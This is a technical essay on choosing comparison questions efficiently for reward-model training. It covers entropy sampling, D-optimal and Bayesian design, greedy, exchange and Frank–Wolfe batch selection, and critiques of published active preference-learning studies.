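| F or C | 0.027 | 5.49 | 1.625 | 1.014 |

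*Entropy sampling* selects the question with the least predictable answer. The entropy of an answer is −Σ p_q log p_q, and for pairs it is highest when p is closest to 1/2. The rule therefore selects "A or D?" from the table, although that question has the smallest effect on det M.

A better measure is the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights θ, which is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy it would still have if the developer knew θ. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) describes entropy sampling as a "point" estimate of this quantity, because it uses a single value of θ. But with a single value of θ, the two entropies are equal and their difference is zero, and entropy sampling keeps only the first. For A against D, the answer has an entropy of 0.693, but nearly all of that would remain if the developer knew θ, so learning the answer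 reduces the developer's uncertainty about θ by only about 0.001.

Kessels shows how much efficiency a whole survey can lose this way. The choice sets with the highest entropy gave an information matrix with determinant zero, so Kessels had to replace some of them. The resulting design had a D-efficiency of only 38% with pairs and 40% with sets of three. It would therefore need about two and a half times as many respondents to match the precision of the D-optimal design. The D-optimal designs had 72% and 74% of the maximum entropy, so answers should be fairly unpredictable, but not as unpredictable as possible.

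The opposite rule is to pick the pair with the largest predicted reward gap. In the example this is "F or C?", which people would answer the same way 99.6% of the time. Shen and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use such rules when they care more about finding good examples than about accurate classification, and that a reward model also has to help find responses with high rewards. But if the softmax model is right, confirming that F beats C gives little information about θ. Kessels also built designs from the choice sets with the most predictable answers, and these designs had a D-efficiency below 0.5%.

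A third approach is to *maximize the determinant of Σ zzᵀ*, where z is the feature difference for each pair, without the factors p(1 − p). *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) uses this rule to choose which pairs of items a language model should compare. If W is the current sum of zzᵀ, the best next pair has the largest zᵀW⁻¹z. The developer needs no estimate of the rewards and can choose every comparison before anyone answers. The rule would be the correct D-criterion if each answer were a numerical rating of the reward difference with constant noise. It also works well for choices if all the probabilities are moderate. But it favours extreme options, so in the example it selects "F or B?", which F wins 99.2% of the time. Choosing the pair whose reward difference has the largest variance, zᵀM⁻¹z, selects the same pair. This score is also common, according to Liu and colleagues.

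Shen and colleagues illustrate these differences with a reward that has two peaks on a plane. In each round, every rule selected 200 comparisons among 1,000 random points. Entropy sampling mostly paired points with similar rewards, while the largest-gap rule compared extreme points with many others. The rule that ignores the probabilities chose varied comparisons, but not always between points with similar rewards. The D-criterion also chose varied comparisons, often between several points and one common reference point.

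### When only the order matters

All five criteria measure how precisely the developer knows the weights or the reward differences. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is the wrong goal if the reward model only has to predict which of two responses people prefer. A wide confidence interval for a reward difference doesn't need narrowing if it lies entirely above zero, because the developer already knows which response is better. Asking again is more useful when the interval includes zero, even if that interval is narrower.

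Their simplest rule selects the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the confidence interval) − |θ̂ᵀz|.

This score is how far one end of the interval would have to move inward for the interval to exclude zero. With a half-width of two standard errors, the scores in the running example are 1.63 for "A or B?", 1.20 for "B or C?", 0.12 for "A or D?" and −0.37 for "A or C?". "A or B?" ranks first, as it does under the D-criterion, but "A or D?" now ranks above "A or C?" because the developer already has good evidence that people prefer A to C.

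The advantage can be large when one pair is much closer than the others. Zhao and Jun consider d pairs with unrelated feature differences, where one reward difference is a small number ε and the others are all 1. Choosing the pair with the widest interval spreads the questions over all d pairs until the closest one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their rule soon drops the easy pairs and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 1,000 and 110.

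Both rules still use many answers on the pair that matters least. With ε = 0.01, people prefer the better response 50.25% of the time, and identifying it takes roughly 10,000 answers. A developer would usually be happy to call this pair a tie. The size of a reward difference also matters when the developer trains a policy with the penalized objective. If the reward model ranks two responses correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference between them, the policy will produce the better one far too often. Zhao and Jun's rule is therefore better suited to a reward model used only to rank responses than to one used to train a policy.

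## Choosing before the choice probabilities are known

The scores for the 46th question used the true choice probabilities. A real developer doesn't know these probabilities because they depend on θ, which the developer is asking questions to learn. Statisticians call a design *locally optimal* if it is best for a particular value of θ. It may be poor for other values.

This matters more when the reward differences are large. Suppose the developer can ask only pair questions about A, B and C. At the true weights of the running example, the D-optimal design assigns 37% of the answers to "A or B?", 28% to "A or C?" and 35% to "B or C?". An equal split needs only 0.3% more answers to reach the same determinant. But if the three rewards were 4, 2 and 0, A would be chosen over C 98% of the time. The D-optimal design would then omit "A or C?" and split the answers equally between the other two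 pairs. An equal split over all three pairs would need 30% more answers to reach the same determinant.

Kahle and colleagues derive inequalities that describe the region of weights where such a chain of comparisons is D-optimal. For three options with B's reward midway between the others, the chain is D-optimal when neighbouring rewards differ by more than about 1.06, so that the better neighbour wins more than 74% of the time. They suggest running a small screening experiment first. If its estimates all lie within one region, the developer knows which design to use without knowing the exact weights.

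### Assuming that all options are equally likely

The simplest solution is to set every choice probability to 1/K, which is the same as assuming θ = 0. The information matrix becomes

I(S) ≈ (1/K²) Σ_(q<l) (x_q − x_l)(x_q − x_l)ᵀ.

The developer can choose all the comparisons in advance without guessing what people prefer. When reward differences are small, the chosen comparisons are close to optimal.

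Schacht and colleagues use this approximation to choose images. They argue that 1/K is the average choice probability under a prior that treats the options symmetrically, and that computing a proper average for every possible set of options would take too long. They also want the design not to depend on a guess that may be wrong.

The approximation also simplifies their optimization. They optimize K generators, each of which produces one option in every set, instead of picking the sets directly. When the choice probabilities are fixed at 1/K, the expected information depends only on how often each generator produces each option, so they don't have to sum over all the possible combinations.

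Their simplified formula contains an error, however, because its derivation treats the features of two options as independent even when both are the same option. For sets of K options, this overstates the information from randomness within each generator by a factor of K/(K − 1), or 4/3 for the sets of four in their experiments. For K = 1, the formula gives positive information, although a choice from a single option provides none. The optimization will therefore somewhat overrate generators that each vary a lot, compared with generators that differ from one another.

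### Why average probabilities overstate the information

Even if 1/K is the correct average probability, putting it into the formula doesn't give the average information. For a pair,

mean of p(1 − p) = p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p),

where p̄ is the mean of p over the prior. If the reward gap is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2, then p̄ is exactly 1/2, but the mean of p(1 − p) is about 0.15 instead of 0.25. Often one option is well ahead and the answer is predictable, even though the developer can't say in advance which option it will be.

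The same happens with larger sets. The information along a direction v is the variance of vᵀx, which equals Σ p_q(vᵀx_q)² minus the square of Σ p_q vᵀx_q. The sum is linear in the probabilities and the subtracted square is convex, so the information is a concave function of the probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, its average is at most its value at the average probabilities. The difference is the covariance of the mean feature vector x̄, which changes as θ varies over the prior:

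E[I(S)] = I(S) at the average probabilities − Cov(x̄).

If the overstatement were the same for every comparison, it wouldn't change which design is best under the D-criterion without a penalty. But it grows with the difference between the options. Suppose a feature's weight has a standard normal prior, and the developer can choose pairs that differ by 1, 2 or 4 units of that feature:

| Feature difference | Information at p = 1/2 | Average information | Overstated by |
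|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 65% |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.46 | 174% |

The approximation therefore favours extreme options too strongly. Doubling the feature difference always quadruples the approximate information, while the average information grows by a factor of 2.9 at the first doubling and 2.4 at the second.

With more than two options, the average probabilities can also differ from 1/K. Suppose a developer shows people a mild, a medium and a strong version of a trait. Whether people like the trait or not, the medium version rarely has the highest reward. If the reward gap between neighbours is normal with standard deviation 2, people choose the medium version 19% of the time on average. Schacht and colleagues say that the approximation is reasonable for K > 2 only if the options are diverse or symmetric.

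Their simulations with known weights may not reveal this bias. The weight vector has length 1, so if the feature vectors also have length 1, any two rewards differ by at most 2, and p(1 − p) is at least 0.105. The bias would be more serious for a user with stronger preferences.

### Using a guess at the weights

A developer often knows something about θ, for example from a pilot study or an earlier reward model. The natural approach is to use this knowledge to guess θ, compute the choice probabilities from the guess, and find the locally optimal design. Some design software requires such a guess. According to its manual, the %ChoicEff macro in the statistics package SAS needs true or assumed weights before it can search for a design.

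Huber and Zwerina show that a reasonable nonzero guess at the weights leads to more efficient choice surveys than the traditional assumption that they are all zero. Researchers can measure the saving with the *D-error*, the determinant of M⁻¹ raised to the power 1/d, which is inversely proportional to the number of respondents. Suppose a researcher calculates the D-error at the weights they anticipate and gets 0.6 for a design built on zero weights and 0.4 for one built on the anticipated weights. The second design would need a third fewer respondents for the same precision.

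This saving assumes that the anticipated weights are correct. *Designs for Stated Preference Experiments* finds that the effect of wrong weights varies widely with how far they are from the true weights.

A design based on a wrong guess about the rewards can also be less efficient than one that uses no guess. The table below compares an equal split over the three pairs with the chain that is optimal for rewards of 4, 2 and 0. A design's efficiency is the number of answers the best pair design for the true rewards would need, as a share of the number that design needs.

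| True rewards of A, B and C | Equal split | Half "A or B?", half "B or C?" |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 77% | 100% |
| 1.10, 0.69, 0 | 99.7% | 92% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 87% |
| −2, 2, 0 | 77% | 41% |

If the guess exaggerates the reward differences, the chain loses at most 13% of its efficiency. In the last row, the guess puts the options in the wrong order. The chain uses half the answers on "A or B?", where people choose B 98% of the time, and needs about 2.4 times as many answers as the best design. A guess is therefore safer when the developer is confident about the order of the options, even if the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

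### Averaging over a prior

A developer can specify a prior distribution for θ, rather than rely on one guess, and choose the design with the best average performance. In the general form of this approach, described in *Bayesian Design of Experiments using Approximate Coordinate Exchange (2015)*, the developer assigns a utility to each combination of design, weights and answers, then chooses the design with the highest mean utility over the weights and answers that the prior predicts. Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, note that this framework also justifies the choice of criterion, because different utilities lead to different criteria.

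A common utility is the *information gain*. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design (2023)* defines it as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior, the distribution of θ after the answer. The developer doesn't know the answer yet, so they choose the design that maximizes the average gain over possible answers, called the *expected information gain*. This equals the mutual information between the answer and θ. It is easy to calculate for a single comparison. The developer draws many values of θ from the prior, computes the choice probabilities for each, and subtracts the mean entropy of these probabilities from the entropy of their mean.

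With few answers, half the D-gain can greatly overestimate the expected information gain, and much of the excess can come from using a single value of p. For a pair whose reward gap has a normal prior with mean zero, the three calculations give:

| Standard deviation of the gap | Half the D-gain at p = 1/2 | Half the D-gain with the mean of p(1 − p) | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
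| 1 | 0.112 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.805 | 0.450 | 0.402 |

Replacing 1/4 with the average value of p(1 − p) removes nearly all the error in the first two rows and most of it in the third. A developer can therefore keep the simple D-criterion and account for uncertainty about θ by averaging p(1 − p) over a few hundred draws.

The exact calculation becomes impractical when many comparisons are chosen together, because N paired comparisons have 2^N possible sets of answers. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) describes the two usual shortcuts. The first replaces the posterior with a normal distribution whose inverse covariance is the prior's plus the Fisher information of the new answers, which turns the expected information gain into the average of a log determinant. The second replaces that average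 with the log determinant's value at the most probable θ. Together they reduce the Bayesian calculation to the D-criterion with a plug-in estimate. Both approximations improve as answers accumulate.

### How close a pair should be

Huber and Zwerina attribute the gains from a good guess to *utility balance*, meaning that the options in each set have similar choice probabilities. Whether people should therefore always compare responses that are almost equally good depends on which properties of the pair the developer can change.

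If all the candidate pairs have feature differences of the same length, the information along each difference is proportional to p(1 − p), and a 50:50 pair is best. But suppose the developer can lengthen the difference along one direction, for example by comparing replies with more and fewer correct statements. In the earlier example with a single feature of weight ln 3, the most informative pair had a favourite that won 92% of the time. This percentage is the same for any weight, because the information is proportional to t²p(1 − p), where t is the reward gap. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

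t(2p − 1) = 2.

The solution is a gap of about 2.4.

| Favourite wins | Reward gap t | t²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| 92% | 2.40 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.21 |

Along a single direction, closely matched pairs are therefore a poor choice. Even a pair whose favourite is chosen 99% of the time gives about five times as much information as one whose favourite is chosen 60% of the time.

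Close calls are useful when two responses differ a lot in ways that offset each other. At the true weights of the running example, a response with five correct statements and no politeness is about as good as one with no correct statements and a politeness score of eight. People would split almost evenly between them, and their choices would give precise information about how many units of politeness are worth one correct statement.

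A design made up only of exact toss-ups can determine the ratios of the weights but not their overall size. In a toss-up, θᵀz = 0, so multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the choice probability. The ratios, together with the signs, are enough to rank responses, but training a policy with the penalized objective also requires the overall size. A developer who needs it can include some pairs with a clear favourite, ideally one that wins about 92% of the time.

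That figure assumes that the developer already knows the weight fairly well. If its sign is uncertain, a single answer about two extreme responses can be very informative, because it shows whether people like the feature. In the last table of the previous section, the expected information gain keeps rising with the spread of the gap and approaches its maximum of ln 2 for very extreme pairs. Asking the same extreme question again would reveal almost nothing more, so this argument doesn't apply to a round of identical questions. When many people will answer one question and the weight has a normal prior with mean zero, the average logarithm of the information is highest when the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.9.

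### Working in rounds

Developers can also collect answers in rounds and use plug-in probabilities. After each round, they refit θ, recompute the choice probabilities and choose the next comparisons. Schacht and colleagues propose a variant of their method that works this way, using 1/K for the choice probabilities in the first round and estimated probabilities after that.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues use a similar procedure to decide whom to ask. They start by having a random set of people each rank all the options. Then they repeatedly fit the model, compute the information so far, and pick the next person by attributes such as age. They treat the "empirical Fisher" and the negative Hessian as interchangeable in their formulas, but the two generally differ for any particular set of answers, so the choice between them can affect whom the algorithm asks next.

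Working in rounds lets the design adapt to what people actually prefer, and a poor initial guess affects only the early questions. But the first estimates are noisy, and an error in them can make the next round much less useful. Suppose ten people compare A with C, and the developer uses the estimated weight on correctness to choose a difference in correctness with a predicted reward gap of 2.4.

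| Choices of A out of 10 | Estimated weight | Difference chosen | Actual chance that the favourite wins | Information compared with the best difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.1 | 77% | 58% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 5.9 | 99.8% | 14% |

Neither result is unusual, since the probability of nine choices of A is 19% and that of six is 15%. The lower estimate is worse because it leads the developer to ask questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. So while the estimate is uncertain, it is safer to choose a somewhat smaller difference than the formula gives.

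Both errors would tend to correct themselves, because the developer keeps asking about correctness and would notice that the favourite wins more or less often than predicted. An error can last much longer if it makes the developer stop asking the questions that would expose it. Suppose that five people compare A with C and all choose A, which happens 24% of the time, while B beats C by three to two. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the fitted model predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, although the true figure is 75%. Entropy sampling would now select "B or C?", because that answer is the least predictable. More answers wouldn't make it predictable, since B beats C only two thirds of the time, so entropy sampling would probably keep selecting this question indefinitely and the developer would never learn that A's lead over C was overestimated.

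The D-criterion would select "A or B?" next, even with the same wrong estimate, because A's reward is still very uncertain and this outweighs the predictability of the answer. It protects less against a wrong estimate when the penalty is strong or the prior is confident but wrong, because M then already contains a lot of supposed information about the neglected weight.

Jayasinghe and colleagues guard against this problem by choosing some pairs at random, as their convergence guarantee requires. In their simulations, selecting pairs by entropy recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, selecting pairs by the expected improvement in how well the items were separated worked better. Selection by entropy may have done well because they use a full posterior distribution instead of a single estimate. After five wins in a row, averaging over the remaining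 uncertainty gives a sixth win a lower probability than a single estimate would.

A developer who works with a single estimate can get part of this benefit by drawing values of θ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance M⁻¹, then averaging each candidate's gain over the draws. M⁻¹ is unreliable after a few answers, so the first round should still cover every weight with moderate feature differences.

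## Selecting a batch from a large pool of candidates

A developer who works in rounds has to choose each batch of comparisons before any of its answers arrive. Scoring each candidate separately and sending the top ones to annotators tends to select almost the same question many times. Suppose nobody has answered yet, the fit has a penalty of λ = 0.1, and the developer wants ten pair answers about A, B and C. At the true weights, one answer to "A or B?" would multiply the determinant of M by 5.80, one to "B or C?" by 3.22 and one to "A or C?" by 2.88. Separate scoring would therefore send "A or B?" to all ten people. Their answers would raise det M from 0.01 to 0.49 but give no information about how A or B compares with C. Asking "A or B?" four times and the other two questions three times each would raise det M to 1.88.

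Repetition among candidate pairs is harder to notice in a large pool. If one of ten replies to a prompt is much longer than the rest, all nine pairs that include it have similar feature differences and may all score highly. Once people have answered two or three of these pairs, the others would add little information.

Developers can't avoid the problem by trying every possible batch, because there are far too many. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose ten pairs from the 45,000 in the earlier budget example, and the number of ways to choose 2,000 has more than 3,500 digits. Developers therefore build a good batch step by step, improve an existing one, or solve an easier problem and convert the solution into a batch.

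### Greedy selection

Greedy selection adds one question at a time and takes account of those already in the batch. For pairs, with w = p(1 − p), it works as follows:

1. Compute M⁻¹ from the answers so far and the penalty, and give each candidate the score w zᵀM⁻¹z.
2. Add the candidate with the highest score to the batch.
3. Update M as if someone had already answered that question, and adjust all the scores.
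4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

Step 3 doesn't require the answer, because the information in a choice is the same whichever option the person chooses. In the example, the first three picks are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?". After ten picks, the batch contains four, three and three copies of these questions, which is the best of the 66 possible batches.

With the Sherman–Morrison formula, once the program has computed the vector M⁻¹z for the question it just added, it can update each remaining score with a single dot product. With 45,000 candidates and 768 weights, this takes about 35 million multiplications per pick, or 70 billion for a batch of 2,000. Recomputing every score from M⁻¹ would take several hundred times as many.

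Under the D-criterion, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible total gain. George Nemhauser and colleagues' 1978 proof gives this guarantee because log det M is *submodular*, meaning that the gain from a question never rises as the batch grows. Each added question makes M larger, so the variance zᵀM⁻¹z can only fall, and the gain log(1 + w zᵀM⁻¹z) falls with it.

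This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the logarithm of the determinant. In the example, the best batch multiplies the determinant by 188, and 63% of the logarithm of 188 corresponds to a factor of only 27. Ten copies of "A or B?" give a factor of 49, so even that poor batch would satisfy the guarantee. Greedy selection usually does much better than this bound.

The V-criterion isn't submodular in general. Suppose M is the identity matrix and only the correctness weight matters. An answer to "A or B?" lowers the variance of that weight by 0.16. If the developer already knew the politeness weight exactly, the same answer would lower that variance by 0.19, because B would be a better reference point. A developer can still select questions greedily under the V-criterion, but the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

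### A test of greedy selection in reinforcement learning

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses greedy selection to learn a reward from comparisons of trajectories. The algorithm first collects pairs of trajectories, without asking about them, until answers to all the collected pairs would raise the determinant by a set factor. It then selects questions greedily, with repeats allowed, and stops early if the selected questions reach the determinant that one question about every pair would give. Annotators can answer a whole batch in parallel, and the number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

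The matrix in this algorithm is λ times the identity plus the sum of zzᵀ, so it uses only feature differences. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues explain that they can update this matrix and its inverse quickly after each question, unlike a matrix that includes the choice probabilities. This is a weak reason to leave out the probabilities in batch selection, because the estimate of θ doesn't change while the program fills a batch, so p(1 − p)zzᵀ allows the same fast update. The program would have to rebuild the matrix only when it refits θ, once per batch.

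They also require λ to be greater than 1 for the greedy guarantee. The gain in log det M over the starting matrix is submodular for any positive λ, so this condition matters only for a guarantee on log det M itself.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated cart balancing a pole, and used the simulator's own reward function to generate the preferences. Over ten runs, the policies performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. With greedy selection, the algorithm reached the highest reward and needed considerably fewer questions than without it. This comparison isolates the effect of selection well, but it covers only one simple task and uses no human answers. The saving also depends on the problem. According to a lower bound they cite, in the worst case the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

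### Exchange algorithms

An exchange algorithm starts with a complete batch, which can be random or the result of greedy selection. It looks for a question in the batch and a candidate outside it whose exchange would raise the determinant, makes the best such swap, and repeats until no swap helps. Replacing a pair with feature difference y by one with difference z multiplies the determinant by

(1 + w_z zᵀM⁻¹z)(1 − w_y yᵀM⁻¹y) + w_z w_y (zᵀM⁻¹y)².

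The first factor is the gain from adding the new question, and the second is the loss from removing the old one. The last term corrects for the overlap between the two questions, since removing a question loses less information if its replacement covers the same direction.

If the batch starts as ten copies of "A or B?", the best first swap replaces one copy with "B or C?" and nearly doubles the determinant, from 0.49 to 0.94. Five more swaps lead to the same batch that greedy selection produced.

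Each swap improves the batch, so the search must end, but it can end at a batch that no single swap improves even though a better batch exists. Developers therefore often run it from several starting points. It is also slower than greedy selection. Choosing a batch of 2,000 from 45,000 candidates allows 86 million possible swaps, and checking them all once takes about as much computation as the entire greedy run. However, the method works with any criterion, because it doesn't rely on submodularity.

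### Replacing the batch with shares

The third approach ignores for the moment that the number of times a question is asked must be a whole number. Let π_S be the share of the answers that go to the comparison with option set S. The information per answer is then

M_π = Σ π_S I(S),

and the developer looks for the shares that maximize log det M_π. This function is concave in the shares, so there are no local maxima to get stuck in.

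A simple test shows whether a set of shares is optimal. If the developer moves a small fraction α of all the answers to comparison S, log det M_π changes at the rate

tr(M_π⁻¹ I(S)) − d,

where tr is the trace and d is the number of weights. If the trace exceeds d for any candidate, asking that question more often would improve the design. If it exceeds d for none, concavity implies that no other shares are better. This is the choice-model form of a theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960. For a pair, the trace is p(1 − p) zᵀM_π⁻¹z, the same quantity that greedy selection uses as a score.

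In the running example d is 2, so a design fails if any question has a value above 2:

| Question | Equal split over the three pairs | Everyone asked "A, B or C?" |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2.11 | 1.20 |
| A or C | 1.86 | 1.50 |
| B or C | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| A, B or C | 2.80 | 2.00 |

The equal split fails the test even if the developer can ask only about pairs, and fails by more if three-way questions are allowed. Asking everyone the three-way question passes, so it is D-optimal if all four questions cost the same. "B or C?" is exactly at the limit because half of the people pick A. If more than half did, too many answers to the three-way question would show only that the person prefers A, and it would be better to ask some people "B or C?"

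The test also shows how far a design could be from the optimum, because log det M_π can rise by at most the highest value minus d. For the equal split, with only pairs allowed, that difference is 0.107. The split is therefore at least 95% efficient, which is consistent with the 99.7% found earlier.

### Frank–Wolfe and rounding

The *Frank–Wolfe algorithm* turns the test into a search:

1. Start with shares for which M_π has an inverse.
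2. Find the comparison with the highest value of tr(M_π⁻¹ I(S)).
3. Reduce all shares by a fraction α and give the freed share to that comparison, with α chosen to maximize log det M_π.
4. Stop when the highest value is close enough to d, and otherwise return to step 2.

For pairs, the best fraction to move is α = (v − d) / (d(v − 1)), where v is the highest value. Starting from the equal split, the first step moves 4.8% of the answers to "A or B?", raising its share from 33% to 37%. Later steps approach the D-optimal shares given earlier. Unlike greedy selection, the algorithm can correct an early choice, because every step reduces the shares of earlier choices.

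The developer then has to turn the shares into a batch. For ten answers, the optimal shares give 3.7 copies of "A or B?", 2.8 of "A or C?" and 3.5 of "B or C?", which can sensibly be rounded to four, three and three. With thousands of candidates, many of the expected counts may be below one, and rounding can change the design a lot.

A simple alternative is to draw each question at random according to the shares. For pairs and a fit without a penalty, n random draws multiply the expected determinant by

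(1 − 1/n)(1 − 2/n) … (1 − (d − 1)/n),

compared with the ideal design with fractional counts. For ten answers and two weights this is 0.9. For 2,000 answers and 768 weights, the loss is equivalent to discarding about 20% of the answers. Greedy selection avoids this randomness, and so does an exchange search that starts from the rounded shares. The ideal value is still useful as an upper limit against which to judge the resulting batch.

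All three procedures can use either plug-in choice probabilities or feature differences alone. The published methods in this section use feature differences alone, except for one proposed variant.

### Choosing which items to rank

When people rank several items at once, there can be too many candidates to score. A developer can choose ten of 100 answers to a search query to show in about 17 trillion ways, which makes even one full pass through step 2 of Frank–Wolfe impossible. In each iteration, Thekumparampil and colleagues first compute zᵀM_π⁻¹z for each of the 4,950 pairs of answers, so the score of a set of ten is the sum of 45 stored numbers. They then score a random sample of the sets, up to 100,000 in one experiment, and choose the best one.

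The random version still provably converges, but the proven bound on the number of steps grows with the number of sets divided by the sample size. That ratio is about 170 million in this case. The proof makes the very pessimistic assumption that a step makes no progress if its sample misses the best set. In the reported experiments, about 100 steps were usually enough. With 161,700 possible sets of three, 100 steps took under three minutes. However, a developer can't fully check the result with the Kiefer–Wolfowitz test, because a sample of sets can show that a design fails the test but not that it passes.

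Their matrix is the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs in a set and does not depend on the choice probabilities. When all rewards are equal, the matrix is proportional to the Plackett–Luce information in a ranking. They also assume that θ and the feature vectors have length at most 1, so no two rewards differ by more than 2 and p(1 − p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25. For pairs, the chosen shares are therefore at least 42% as efficient as the D-optimal ones.

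Thekumparampil and colleagues simulated rankings of two or three answers from random weights, using three question-answering datasets. They fitted the model to between 100 and 1,000 rankings, repeated each experiment 100 times, and measured how many pairs of answers the fitted model put in the wrong order. Their method made fewer errors than choosing sets at random or using clustering to choose representative sets. On the Nectar dataset, where they used 30,000 randomly chosen questions with seven answers each, they describe the reduction in sample size as an order of magnitude.

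The other two datasets were an easier test than they appear. For each, the simulation used a single question with 100 answers. It formed 100 features by multiplying each of ten numbers describing the question by each of ten describing the answer. Because the question never changed, these features varied only with the answer's ten numbers, so the model effectively had ten weights to learn.

A second experiment used existing relevance rankings instead of simulated ones, and the method again beat random selection. Those rankings were fixed, with no random noise, so the experiment mainly shows the benefit of covering varied answers. Neither experiment included a design with plug-in probabilities, so it is unclear how much using the simpler matrix reduces accuracy.

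### Designing generators instead of picking options

A text-to-image system can produce new options at any time, so a developer doesn't need a fixed pool. Schacht and colleagues optimize K policies, each of which generates one option per question. In their main experiments K is four, and each policy builds a prompt in six steps. It first picks a subject and then adds words for ambience, style, composition, lighting and detail. After each step, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns the four prompts so far into images and the user picks the best one, so one *episode* contains six choices.

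The vocabulary has about 5,000 entries. If they were spread evenly over the six steps, there would be more than 10¹⁷ complete prompts, far too many to list. Schacht and colleagues instead optimize the *visitation frequencies*, the probability that each policy picks each entry at each step. Once they set every choice probability to 1/K, their formula for the expected information depends only on these frequencies:

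I_h = Σ d̄_h(s) x_s x_sᵀ − x̄_h x̄_hᵀ.

Here d̄_h(s) is the frequency of entry s at step h, averaged over the policies, x_s is its feature vector, and x̄_h is the mean of the feature vectors under these frequencies. The D-, A- and V-criteria of the total are concave in the frequencies, so the Frank–Wolfe algorithm applies.

At each Frank–Wolfe step, the program computes how much the criterion would rise if a policy picked a given entry more often. It treats this number as a reward and finds the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. For the D-criterion, the reward of an entry is, apart from constants,

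(x_s − x̄_h)ᵀM⁻¹(x_s − x̄_h).

The policy therefore gets a high reward for entries that differ from the average in directions where the weights are still uncertain. The experiments use a V-criterion that targets reward differences between entries of the same category.

If the program solves each of these problems exactly, the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. In the experiments, these problems are very easy because picking a word doesn't affect which words are available later, so the best policy takes the highest-reward word each time. The whole optimization took about ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Reinforcement learning would matter more where early choices restrict later ones.

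### Whether the policies need to differ

Schacht and colleagues say their objective favours policies that differ from one another. But the formula contains only the average frequencies, so K identical policies score the same as K different ones with the same average. The rewards are also the same for every policy, so if all the policies start out the same, as in the paper's algorithm, and the program breaks ties the same way for each, they stay identical throughout.

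This follows from the error in the simplified formula described earlier, and it can reduce the information collected. Suppose that half of all images should be sunny. If two policies always produce sunny images and the other two never do, every question offers two of each. If all four policies instead choose at random with equal probability, some questions show four sunny images or none. The formula gives both designs the same score, but the second provides only three quarters as much information about the preference for sun. With sets of four, identical policies lose at most a quarter of the information that different policies with the same average frequencies would provide.

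A second version of the method avoids this problem by computing the information from the sets of prompts the policies actually produce, so its objective rewards differences between them. The policies are four copies of GPT-2, a small language model, which write prompts freely. They are trained by trial and error with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method that isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. After 200 rounds, log det M had risen and the prompts formed four distinct clusters. These results show that the optimization works, but not that the questions help to predict anyone's preferences.

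The main version also optimizes the features of single vocabulary entries, while users compare images made from partial prompts. Schacht and colleagues prove that the partial prompts provide at least a quarter of the calculated information if each prompt's features are the sum of its parts' features. The experiments use embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents text and images as vectors, and a prompt's CLIP embedding is not the sum of its parts' embeddings.

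### The test with a simulated user

The first experiments used three simulated users with known weights, each taken from the CLIP embedding of a sentence, such as one about bright sunshine. Over 25 runs per user, the designed questions led to more accurate estimates of the weights than random questions did. They also led to better predictions on pairs of prompts made from words that hadn't appeared in the questions.

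In the larger test, GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that can read images, made the choices in place of a person. It received a short description of a style and picked the image that matched it best. For each of ten styles, Schacht and colleagues fitted the weights to 50 episodes (300 choices) and predicted the 60 choices in ten further episodes. They repeated this with three different sets of test episodes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

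| Style | Designed questions | Random questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk | 81.1% | 52.8% | +28.3 |
| Ancient | 71.7% | 48.9% | +22.8 |
| Watercolor | 61.7% | 39.4% | +22.2 |
| Futuristic | 77.2% | 57.2% | +20.0 |
| Medieval | 66.7% | 50.6% | +16.1 |
| Sunny | 48.9% | 35.0% | +13.9 |
| Minimalist | 53.9% | 45.6% | +8.3 |
| Noir | 47.2% | 51.7% | −4.4 |
| Landscape | 51.1% | 61.7% | −10.6 |
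| Forest | 45.0% | 67.8% | −22.8 |
| Average | 60.4% | 51.1% | +9.4 |

The average gain is encouraging but uncertain. If the ten styles are a sample of the styles users might want, the standard error of the average difference is about 5.3 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +21. The designed questions had a larger advantage with fewer episodes, because their average accuracy was already about 60% after ten episodes, while accuracy with random questions was lower when there was less data. Another 40 episodes of designed questions hardly improved the predictions, so something other than the number of answers was probably limiting accuracy.

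The comparison may also favour the designed questions. According to the protocol, each method had its own 60 episodes, from which its test episodes were drawn, so the two methods seem to have been tested on different questions. Designed questions show images that differ more, which may make the model's choices easier to predict even with equally good weights. Testing both sets of weights on the same questions would settle this.

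The paper's only evidence from a person is a preliminary study with one participant, who liked green, forest-like images. The study shows the images that each set of learned weights ranked highest for four new prompts, but doesn't measure how well the weights predicted the participant's choices. That measurement would have been especially useful because forest and landscape were the two styles in which designed questions did worst with GPT-4.1-mini.

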